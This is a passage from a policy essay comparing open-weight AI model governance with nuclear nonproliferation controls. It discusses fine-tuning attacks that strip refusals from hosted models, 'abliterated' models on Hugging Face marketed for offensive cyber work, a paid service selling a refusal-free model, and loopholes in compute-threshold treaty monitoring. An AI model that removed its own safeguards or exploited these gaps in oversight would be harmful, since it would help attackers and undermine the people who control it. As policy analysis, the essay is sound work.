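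Meta can enforce the Llama licence's rule for very large companies because it knows who they are and can sue them. The ban on military use is much harder to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese researchers had used a Llama model for military purposes despite the ban. Meta could say that the use was unauthorised, but it couldn't turn the model off. A licence that prohibited safeguard removal would have the same weakness, because the people most likely to cause harm would ignore it, although hospitals and established companies would mostly obey it.

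A developer that delays releasing a model's weights keeps full control of the model for a short time. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it sold access through its own service and withheld the weights for about two weeks while security partners tested the model. If they had found something alarming enough, Z.ai could have cancelled the release. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models, and can keep that restriction for as long as they want.

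Z.ai's two-week delay was useful mainly for testing the model. A longer one would have helped defenders more, because two weeks is not long to repair software. Mozilla's Firefox team used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in version 150 of the browser, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*. Firefox normally gets a new version about every four weeks, although urgent fixes can go out sooner. Many organisations take far longer than four weeks to install updates.

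A provider that hosts a model can change its filters at any time, and the change applies to every customer at once. Its monitoring has gaps, because criminals can open accounts under false names and some business customers pay for terms under which the provider doesn't keep their requests. Customers can also use a hosted model's answers to train their own models, which the provider doesn't control.

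Hosted fine-tuning resembles reprocessing at a plant that the supplier runs. The provider can check the customer's training examples beforehand and test whether the new model still refuses harmful requests. These checks would help the hospital whose fine-tuning accidentally removed most of its model's refusals, if it could send its patient records to the provider.

These checks can fail. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove the refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents. The following year Danny Halawi and colleagues did the same to GPT-4 with training data that looked harmless on inspection. Their version carried out harmful instructions 99 percent of the time.

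So a provider can't count on spotting a malicious fine-tuning job, just as nuclear inspectors can't count on measuring every kilogram in a reprocessing plant. What happens afterwards is very different from the open-weight case, though. Once the provider learns of the problem, it can delete the altered model and close the account, and the customer has no copy to pass on. (This advantage disappears if the service lets customers download the result.)

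### The June 2026 access order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against its use in attacks. Scientific American reports that within days the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version for vetted users. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

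Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks officials used export controls as a convenient legal tool and really meant to stop Americans from using the models too. Whatever the motive, the government could take two of the world's most capable models away from every user in a few days because the models were hosted. No government has ever been able to do that with an open-weight model.

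Z.ai openly released GLM-5.2 within days of the order. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that the model could match Claude Opus 4.8 on agentic tasks, while officials in Washington were still debating how to restore access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For ordinary programming help, GLM-5.2 was a reasonable substitute that nobody could switch off.

It was a much poorer substitute when used for hacking, since it did less than half as well as even the older Mythos Preview in CAISI's exploit tests. In June, the order therefore kept foreign attackers from getting a hacking ability that they couldn't download elsewhere. By late August they could download GLM-5.3, which did about as well as Mythos Preview but worse than Mythos 5.

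Time like that is valuable if defenders use it, but the order also took the models away from them. Dozens of security experts and executives made this point in an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Swire adds that American banks are exposed to flaws in their foreign partners' systems, so blocking allied defenders makes the United States less safe too. Axios noted, however, that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, which suggests that the order hindered both attackers and defenders less than either side implies.

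The shutdown was temporary, but the damage to trust may last longer. By August, when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, news reports again described Mythos 5 as available to vetted organisations. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, called the order a "very blunt instrument" and expected it to put people off American companies, leaving Chinese ones to capture the market and control how others use AI.

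Woodward's fear makes most sense for services that run on Chinese companies' computers. Z.ai can't switch off a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, just as Meta can't switch off a downloaded copy of Llama, but a developer can train a political slant into a model before releasing it.

A nuclear buyer gets better terms than Anthropic's foreign customers had. A 123 agreement runs for decades, sets out what counts as a breach, and goes through Congress before it takes effect. Anthropic's foreign customers had broken no rule and had no agreement with the US government to appeal to. Trump's late demand that Saudi Arabia recognise Israel suggests that the US can suddenly change its mind about nuclear agreements too, but the buyer can at least appeal to the text.

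### When one supplier holds back and another doesn't

Conditions on nuclear supply can also fail when the buyer has another supplier. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required India to put all its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards to keep receiving American fuel. India refused, and the United States stopped sending fuel for the two American-built reactors at Tarapur. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply it instead, and China and Russia later did so too. France kept the existing safeguards at Tarapur, and the reactors kept running, but India still kept its other facilities closed to inspectors.

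The Nuclear Suppliers Group exists to make that kind of substitution harder. It now has 48 members, including Russia and China. Since 1992 its guidelines have called on members to sell reactors or fuel to countries without weapons status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty only if those countries accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In 2011 the group made the Additional Protocol, or a similar regional arrangement, a condition for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

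The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines aren't binding, and members have stretched them. China has sold Pakistan several reactors since joining, and in 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India. Supporters promised that the exemption would bring sales for American industry, but the Arms Control Association notes that no US company has sold India a reactor since.

The group's members have still been fairly united in refusing to sell the most sensitive technology, partly for commercial reasons. Russia's state company Rosatom likes to sell reactors with fuel for their whole lifetime, so it would lose money if a customer made its own fuel. Menton says that rival suppliers usually ask for fewer assurances than the United States does, but that neither Russia nor China has shown much interest in giving customers enrichment plants.

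AI companies have no equivalent group, and they have less commercial reason to restrict what they supply. A company behind the leaders can win users and weaken rivals that charge for access by giving its weights away. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. However, Z.ai earns money from hosting its models, so it has some reason to keep the best ones to itself, and it may do so if it catches up with the leaders.

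When one supplier drops the conditions that others attach, the consequences are worse for AI models than for reactors. When China sells Pakistan a reactor, every other would-be buyer still has to find a supplier. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone in the world can download them, so what is available to the public depends on the most permissive capable developer, however careful the others are.

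A leading developer that refuses to publish its model hinders attackers only until another developer catches up and publishes one. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, estimated in June that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for hacking was four to seven months. Refusing to publish makes almost no difference to attackers if the developer isn't in the lead.

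A suppliers' group for AI would be small at first, because few companies can train a leading model. But it would need the main Chinese developers as well as the American ones, and it would have to keep adding members as better algorithms made such models cheaper to build. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has also had to expand, from seven members to 48, though reactors have not become much easier to build over that time.

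### Hosted access or open weights

People who prefer hosted access argue that it offers most of the benefits with much less risk. A farmer or a clinic can use a model without owning its weights, just as a country can use reactor fuel without owning an enrichment plant. The provider can fix a safeguard that turns out to be weak and vet the few customers who need more dangerous help.

Their opponents reply that hosted customers depend on a company that can raise its prices, read their requests or cut them off. Under the June order, a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta that had built a public service on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight because of a dispute in Washington. Hosted access also gives a handful of companies, and the two or three governments that can give them orders, a lot of power over what everyone else can do with AI. This is the main argument for open weights, and it gets stronger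 as people rely on AI for more of their work.

Özcan and colleagues describe some signs that wide access spreads the benefits. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, and contributions from Asia, Africa and Latin America surged. They concede that few studies directly measure the economic value of open-weight models. Their estimates come from related fields, such as a study estimating that open-source software will add about 2.2 percent to national economies in the long run. That figure covers decades of ordinary software and doesn't measure how much of the gain would disappear if people used hosted models instead of open-weight ones.

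Open weights also leave their users partly dependent on suppliers. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 still needs expensive chips or a company that rents them, and depends on Z.ai to publish the next version. Old weights don't wear out, but they fall behind newer models within months. This gives developers weak leverage over people who always want the latest model, but hardly any over a criminal group, which can keep using last year's model as long as it works.

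Countries that import nuclear fuel also complain about depending on suppliers, but many accept it because buying enriched uranium is cheaper than making it and several suppliers compete for the business. The IAEA has also kept a reserve of 90 tonnes of enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. A country that has kept to its IAEA safeguards agreement can buy from the reserve if politics interrupts its normal supply.

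Hosted AI could use similar arrangements. Several providers could compete on price while applying the same rules about dangerous requests, and contracts could promise continued service to customers who follow those rules. A neutral body could hold copies of important models and run them for anyone whose provider had cut them off without good reason. But a private contract can't override a government order, so the body would have to keep its copies outside the country that issued the order. Each extra copy would also create another opportunity to steal the weights, and the American government would be unlikely to let a model like Mythos 5 leave the country on those terms.

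The case for hosting is strongest where few people need the dangerous ability and a mistake could kill many people, as in advanced biology. It is weak for te reo Māori speech models and cassava diagnosis models, which are small and add little to what an attacker could do. Much of the disagreement concerns large general models such as GLM-5.3, which are useful for almost everything, including hacking. Even someone who would rather host all of those has to account for the one Z.ai has already published.

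## Which step after release could be controlled

Nobody can take back GLM-5.3 now that it has been released. Z.ai's Hugging Face page for the model has shown more than 410,000 downloads in a single month, and anyone with a copy can make more. To limit the harm from such a model, a government has to find a step between the download and the harm that it can monitor or stop.

There are five plausible steps to control: changing the weights to remove the refusals, training the model much further to make it better at something dangerous, publishing or selling the result, running it, which requires hardware, and, for some harms, a physical step such as ordering synthetic DNA. India's reprocessing did fairly well on the five tests (necessary, hard, visible, done by few, seldom needed). Ordering DNA comes fairly close to that, but the four computing steps do worse.

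A control that doesn't prevent a step may still delay it or reduce the number of people who can benefit from it. One altered copy is enough for everybody only if everybody can find it. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people would use a model without refusals to attempt something terrible, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. If altered copies become so hard to find that all but 50 people give up, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent, even though the altered model still exists. The real benefit would be smaller, because the 50 who persist are probably also the most competent.

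### Changing the weights

Removing a model's refusals is the step most like reprocessing, and it is the worst candidate of the five.

Enforcing a ban on removing safeguards would require the police to detect something that people can do at home. Noam Schwartz of the security company Alice told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is now enough, and one popular tool can finish in a few minutes. That must refer to small models, since GLM-5.3 doesn't fit on any laptop. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes tests in which the Financial Times and Alice removed the safeguards from two medium-sized models, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3, in under ten minutes. According to NPR, Hugging Face listed about 600 models altered by one common method in 2024 and more than 6,000 in May 2026.

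Detecting private alterations would mean monitoring people's own computers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose far stricter controls on AI than any government has adopted. Even they are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

Attackers don't always need to remove a model's refusals. GLM-5.3 attempted every one of Irregular's hacking scenarios with its refusals in place. A model that refuses less also helps honest users. According to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), Hugging Face's security team tried a leading American model before defending the company with GLM-5.2 in July, but the American model's guardrails got in the way. The best argument for a ban on removing refusals is that it would hardly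 affect most defenders, because GLM-5.2 already refuses much less security work as released.

A ban might have more effect on the people who write the tools. Most people who alter models use software that others wrote, and only a few people maintain the popular programs. But these programs are much smaller than models and even easier to copy. Weidmann, who wrote one of them, told NPR that he is working to keep it available if platforms start taking down altered models.

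American law offers little basis for controlling the removal of safeguards. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that no federal policy requires developers to put particular safeguards in their models. The Trump administration's voluntary framework for checking new models before release, announced in August 2026, excludes open-source models. It would be odd to punish someone for removing a safeguard that the law does not require.

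Hospitals, universities and companies would probably obey a ban, and it might give prosecutors an extra charge against someone they had already caught. But it would not have stopped people from posting altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release.

### Training that adds ability

Large-scale post-training, the counterpart of putting fuel back in the reactor, is a much better candidate for control because it takes a lot of computing power and skill.

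GLM-5.3 shows how much capability post-training can add. Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) describes the model as a bet on intensive post-training. It completed 130 of the 869 attack-development tasks in Z.ai's timed test, while GLM-5.2 completed 39. Its score on Terminal Bench 3.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, rose from 4.6 to 28.3.

Z.ai has not published how much computing this took. Its announcement, which Lambert quotes, mentions only "more compute". As a rough guide to the scale, DeepSeek reported in 2025 that turning its earlier V3 model into the reasoning model R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours and cost $294,000. That is nearly 70 times as much computing as Anthropic used to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, and Z.ai may well have used much more.

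The most detailed proposal to limit post-training is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. Their main aim is to stop anyone from building an AI that could destroy humanity, and misuse by criminals is a secondary concern. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors to approve and monitor those above 10²². Post-training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10²³. Scher and colleagues explain that developers have already released the weights of many powerful models, so nobody can stop people from using them, but governments could still prevent large modifications.

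The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The table compares the draft's limits with two real jobs and shows how long each amount of computing would take on the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored. The times for the limits use the chip speed assumed in the draft, which is about two and a half times faster than the speed used earlier for Anthropic's job, so the table gives a range of operations for the real jobs.

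| Job or limit | Operations | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's removal of GLM-5.3's refusals | 3–8 × 10²¹ | about 6 days |
| Draft treaty: monitoring starts | 10²² | 7.3 days |
| Draft treaty: post-training limit | 10²³ | about 73 days |
| DeepSeek's training of R1 from V3 | 2–5 × 10²³ | about a year |
| Draft treaty: limit for new models | 10²⁴ | 2 years |

Even this treaty, which would stop most of the world's leading AI companies from training new models, would let anyone remove a model's refusals without telling an inspector. It should work better against a repeat of what DeepSeek or Z.ai did, because a group hiding a large cluster would also have to hide its electricity use and chip purchases. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that those with fewer than 100 could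 be quite difficult to find.

The post-training limit would be easier to exceed with a few chips than the limit for new models. The draft treats an illegal training run on 16 chips as impractical because it would take two years. But the same chips would reach the post-training limit in about ten weeks, and a patient group could keep going past it. For a model like GLM-5.2, which uses about 40 billion of its parameters for each token, 10²³ operations would allow a nontrivial amount of further training, roughly 400 billion tokens by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token.

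Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over two years, 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²³ now, and the whole job would fall below the monitoring threshold. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban much AI research as well, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea.

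The step can also be measured in ways other than computing. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list several loopholes in laws that rely on training thresholds. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, enlarge it instead of starting again, train a new model on the outputs of an old one, or use more computing when the model answers and less when it learns. Someone could also divide a large modification into several small ones. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the European Commission's guidelines on modified models do not settle whether changes that together pass the one-third threshold count as one modification.

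Skill is probably a bigger obstacle than chips for now. Lambert credits part of GLM-5.3's success to an exceptionally good team with years of practice, and says nobody can simply copy the training environments or the systems needed to run them at scale. But AI models are starting to acquire this skill too. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI agent can post-train another model, Z.ai reports scores of 39.8 for GLM-5.3 and 31.7 for GLM-5.2.

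Controlling this training is difficult mainly because nobody needs to do it themselves if a company does it and publishes the weights. A control aimed only at criminals would have missed GLM-5.3, because its developer, Z.ai, is a listed company selling a programming assistant. An effective limit would have to apply to Z.ai too, and would then stop a great deal of useful work. Z.ai reports that its model's hacking ability grew faster than it expected as it scaled up post-training. The company had the model practise cyber tasks, but some of the gain may have come from getting better at software in general. If so, an inspector couldn't allow training that improves coding without also allowing some improvement in hacking.

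Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. They concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. A narrower rule could require developers to report very large post-training runs on open-weight models and to test the results before publishing them. This would be much less ambitious than the treaty, but it could at least give defenders some warning.

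### Publishing and selling altered models

Publishing an altered model is the most visible of the computing steps, because people who publish one want others to find it. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that many were still there in November.

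Hugging Face does sometimes remove models. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber" ("abliterated" is a common label for a model without refusals). Its uploader, Audnai, still had several similar models on the site, including another GLM-5.3 that users can download after accepting some conditions. Audnai says that model refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Another user offers a GLM-5.3 "built for offensive cybersecurity", whose creators boast that it has produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

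Its policy could support either decision. One clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems". Most altered models answer everything, so their makers can deny having designed them for any particular purpose. ConductAtlas notes that another clause lets the company restrict machine-learning content case by case, without defined criteria. GitHub, where programmers share the tools for altering models, is more permissive. It bans material that directly supports active attacks, but only if the material had no dual-use purpose before the abuse.

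Like Canada's agreement with India, these rules make the mistake of depending on what somebody intends. They also favor people who are discreet, since Audnai could probably have kept the banned model online by giving it a less conspicuous name. Hugging Face could avoid the problem by testing how models behave. It could give each popular upload a standard set of dangerous requests, for example about biological weapons, and restrict downloads of any model that answers them. Testing would cost money, but the company wouldn't have to guess anyone's motives.

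The best evidence on whether removing models achieves anything comes from a different kind of model, image generators. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing them, announced a ban on models made to imitate real people, which users had often used to make pornography. It deleted at least 50,000. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, with help from software that uploaded them in batches. They gave the copies names such as "Test model" and built a separate website where people could look up what each one was.

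The deletions made the models harder for most people to find by chance, but did not stop the hundreds of people in the group that organised the effort to save them. The 5,000 models known to have survived are only about a tenth of what Civitai deleted (more may have survived elsewhere), and someone searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would no longer find them. Civitai also gave its users advance notice, which left them time to evade the ban.

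Language models should be somewhat harder to rescue because they are much bigger. Smaller ones are easy to move, but GLM-5.3 takes up about 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and few websites let strangers download files that large for free. The usual alternative is peer-to-peer sharing, in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. Meta's first Llama model leaked that way in 2023, within about a week of being offered only to approved researchers.

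The hosting platform's follow-through also matters. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that Hugging Face had removed some of the pornographic tools that journalists reported in 2025, but most of their uploaders still seemed to have accounts.

Alan Woodward, the cybersecurity professor who criticised the American access order, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he sees a gap between that and offering the altered model to everyone. This seems right, and it is the main argument for acting against platforms, even though they can't prevent people from removing safeguards. The gap is wider in biology than in hacking because unaltered models already help with hacking.

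何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doesn't think the benefits of these models outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse, told Stokel-Walker that he feels torn. He would like researchers to look for a way to let people customise a model without removing nearly all its limits.

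Selling access is easier to stop than sharing files. Around the start of September 2026, the start-up Abliteration.ai began offering a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals, with plans from $20 a month. The company markets it to security testers and, according to 商傳媒, still blocks sexual content involving children and text about self-harm. Mills reports that the company's models have produced code for stealing saved passwords and instructions for growing dangerous pathogens.

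A service like this may spread the danger more than a file on Hugging Face does, because anyone with $20 can subscribe and hardly anyone can run GLM-5.3 at home. But the company runs the model on computers it controls or rents, so it can see requests, keep logs and close accounts. It advertises audit logs to its business customers. The company also depends on banks and payment companies. Payment companies pressured Civitai into changing its rules, and they could do the same here without any new law.

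Copyright law gives a reasonable idea of what a ban on sales could do. Since 1998, American law has prohibited people from selling tools that bypass the copy protection on films. In 2004 courts ordered 321 Studios to stop selling its popular DVD-copying program, and the company closed. Free programs that do the same thing have been easy to find ever since. The law kept shops and big software companies from offering the tools, so fewer people use them, but it never came close to eliminating them.

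No American law treats the sale of models without refusals in a similar way. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objects that American companies are selling dangerous capabilities without oversight. A ban would push some sellers abroad or towards cryptocurrency. Requiring sellers to verify their customers and block help with biological weapons might work better, since a company that wants legitimate business has a reason to comply.

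### Renting the hardware

The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* points out that a model running on someone's own hardware usually leaves no log that anyone else can see, but models on rented cloud computers may be an exception. Large models tend to run on rented computers. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so GLM-5.3, stored at one byte per parameter, needs at least ten. Renting 16 at $2 an hour each would cost about $770 a day, much less than buying them.

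A few large companies dominate cloud computing, and governments could make them check who their customers are, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train very large AI models. It had not finalised the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would let the department apply export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet. Both measures mainly target China, but the customer records would also help the police after an attack.

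A cloud company that checks its customers' identities still doesn't know what they are doing with the chips they rent. Almost everybody who rents chips has a legitimate purpose, and a criminal can get around the check by using a shell company, a stolen account or a provider in a country that doesn't require one. Banks' identity checks haven't stopped money laundering in decades of use, but they do make it slower and more expensive. A hacking group that wanted to run thousands of copies of a model at once would also need an unusual amount of hardware, so it might stand out from other customers.

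This control can therefore limit the scale of an attack, but some attacks don't require many copies of a model. Someone who wants help with a pathogen needs one copy and perhaps a few weeks of conversation. Monitoring under the draft treaty wouldn't detect that person either, because the 16 chips it leaves unmonitored have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, easily enough to run GLM-5.3.

Smaller models are making hardware less of a barrier. GLM-5.3 is about a third the size of Kimi K3, according to Lambert, and beats it on many tests although it came out only a month later. People can also compress a model to half a byte per parameter, usually with a modest loss of quality. That would shrink GLM-5.3 to about 380 gigabytes. OpenAI designed its larger gpt-oss model to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Lambert expects models with strong hacking abilities to keep shrinking and to become easier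 to modify. If they do, a model as good as GLM-5.3 may fit on one 80-gigabyte chip within a few years, and cloud companies would then see only the largest operations.

### Steps outside the computer

Someone who learns from a model how to make a weapon still has to make it. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call for closer oversight of critical chokepoints in biology, for example by screening DNA orders.

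Researchers who need a particular piece of DNA usually order it from a company that synthesizes it. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a good reason to want it. Laboratories order DNA all the time, but few need sequences from the most dangerous pathogens. A supplier can tell from the order when one does, whereas an inspector can't tell by looking at a rented chip whether someone is using it to remove a model's safeguards.

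The control also works whether the customer got help from GLM-5.3, a hosted model or a library. It doesn't depend on which company released a model or whether anyone removed the model's refusals.

Screening is voluntary for many suppliers and has been patchy. In 2024, MIT researchers reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in response to disguised orders. The following year, a team led by Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often missed them. The team worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing, and the updated versions caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. This is encouraging because it shows that suppliers can improve their screening after someone discovers a weakness, though a developer can't do the same for a model that people have already downloaded.

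The United States issued screening rules in 2024 that applied only to buyers with federal research money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A Senate bill from early 2026, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require suppliers to screen orders. The European Commission proposed its own requirements in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. Any such rule would have to cover the machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves, as well as suppliers in countries with no rule.

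Screening DNA orders can prevent some attempts outright, which none of the computing controls can be relied on to do. It doesn't stop people from using pathogens they steal or get from nature. According to the FBI, the anthrax in the letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a US Army laboratory, so the sender didn't need to order DNA.

Other weapons have physical steps too. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and chemical weapons need ingredients that many governments track. European law restricts the sale of certain ingredients for explosives to the public and requires shops to report suspicious purchases. Some of these controls are decades older than GLM-5.3, and a person who gets advice from a model still needs the materials.

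Cyberattacks mostly lack a step like this. The attacker needs a computer, an internet connection and a target with a flaw, and can buy almost everything else online. The closest thing to one is money. Saxe describes a criminal economy that depends on brokers who sell access to hacked networks, ways to move payments, and markets for attack tools. Police can disrupt all of these, and in July 2025 the British government said it would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. That would hurt a gang that wants money, but not an intelligence service or someone who wants to cause damage. Fraud and propaganda need even less equipment, although fraudsters also have to collect the money.

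Most of the work of preventing hacking falls to the people who defend the networks. Petropoulos and colleagues want stronger security standards for energy grids and nuclear facilities, and Lambert wants governments or industry groups to help prepare all kinds of software for attacks. This work is expensive and never finished, but it also protects against attackers who don't use AI.

It is fortunate that the physical controls are strongest in biology, where removing a model's refusals makes the greatest difference.

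### How the candidates compare

The table applies the five tests to each step. The last column gives the most that a well-run control could plausibly achieve.

| Step | Necessary | Hard | Visible | Done by few | Seldom needed | Best plausible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Often for biology, rarely for hacking | No | Only if someone publishes the result | No | Mostly | Careful organisations comply |
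| Large-scale post-training | Only until somebody publishes a stronger model | Yes, but less each year | Large clusters are | Yes | No | Slower gains and some warning |
| Publishing or selling altered models | Not for skilled users | No | Yes | Many uploaders, few large platforms | Mostly | Fewer people benefit |
| Renting hardware to run large models | For mass attacks, not for one user | Somewhat, but less each year | The rental is, the purpose isn't | No | No | Smaller attacks and better records |
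| Ordering dangerous DNA sequences | For some biological weapons | Using the DNA is | Yes, to the supplier | Yes | Yes | Some attempts fail outright |
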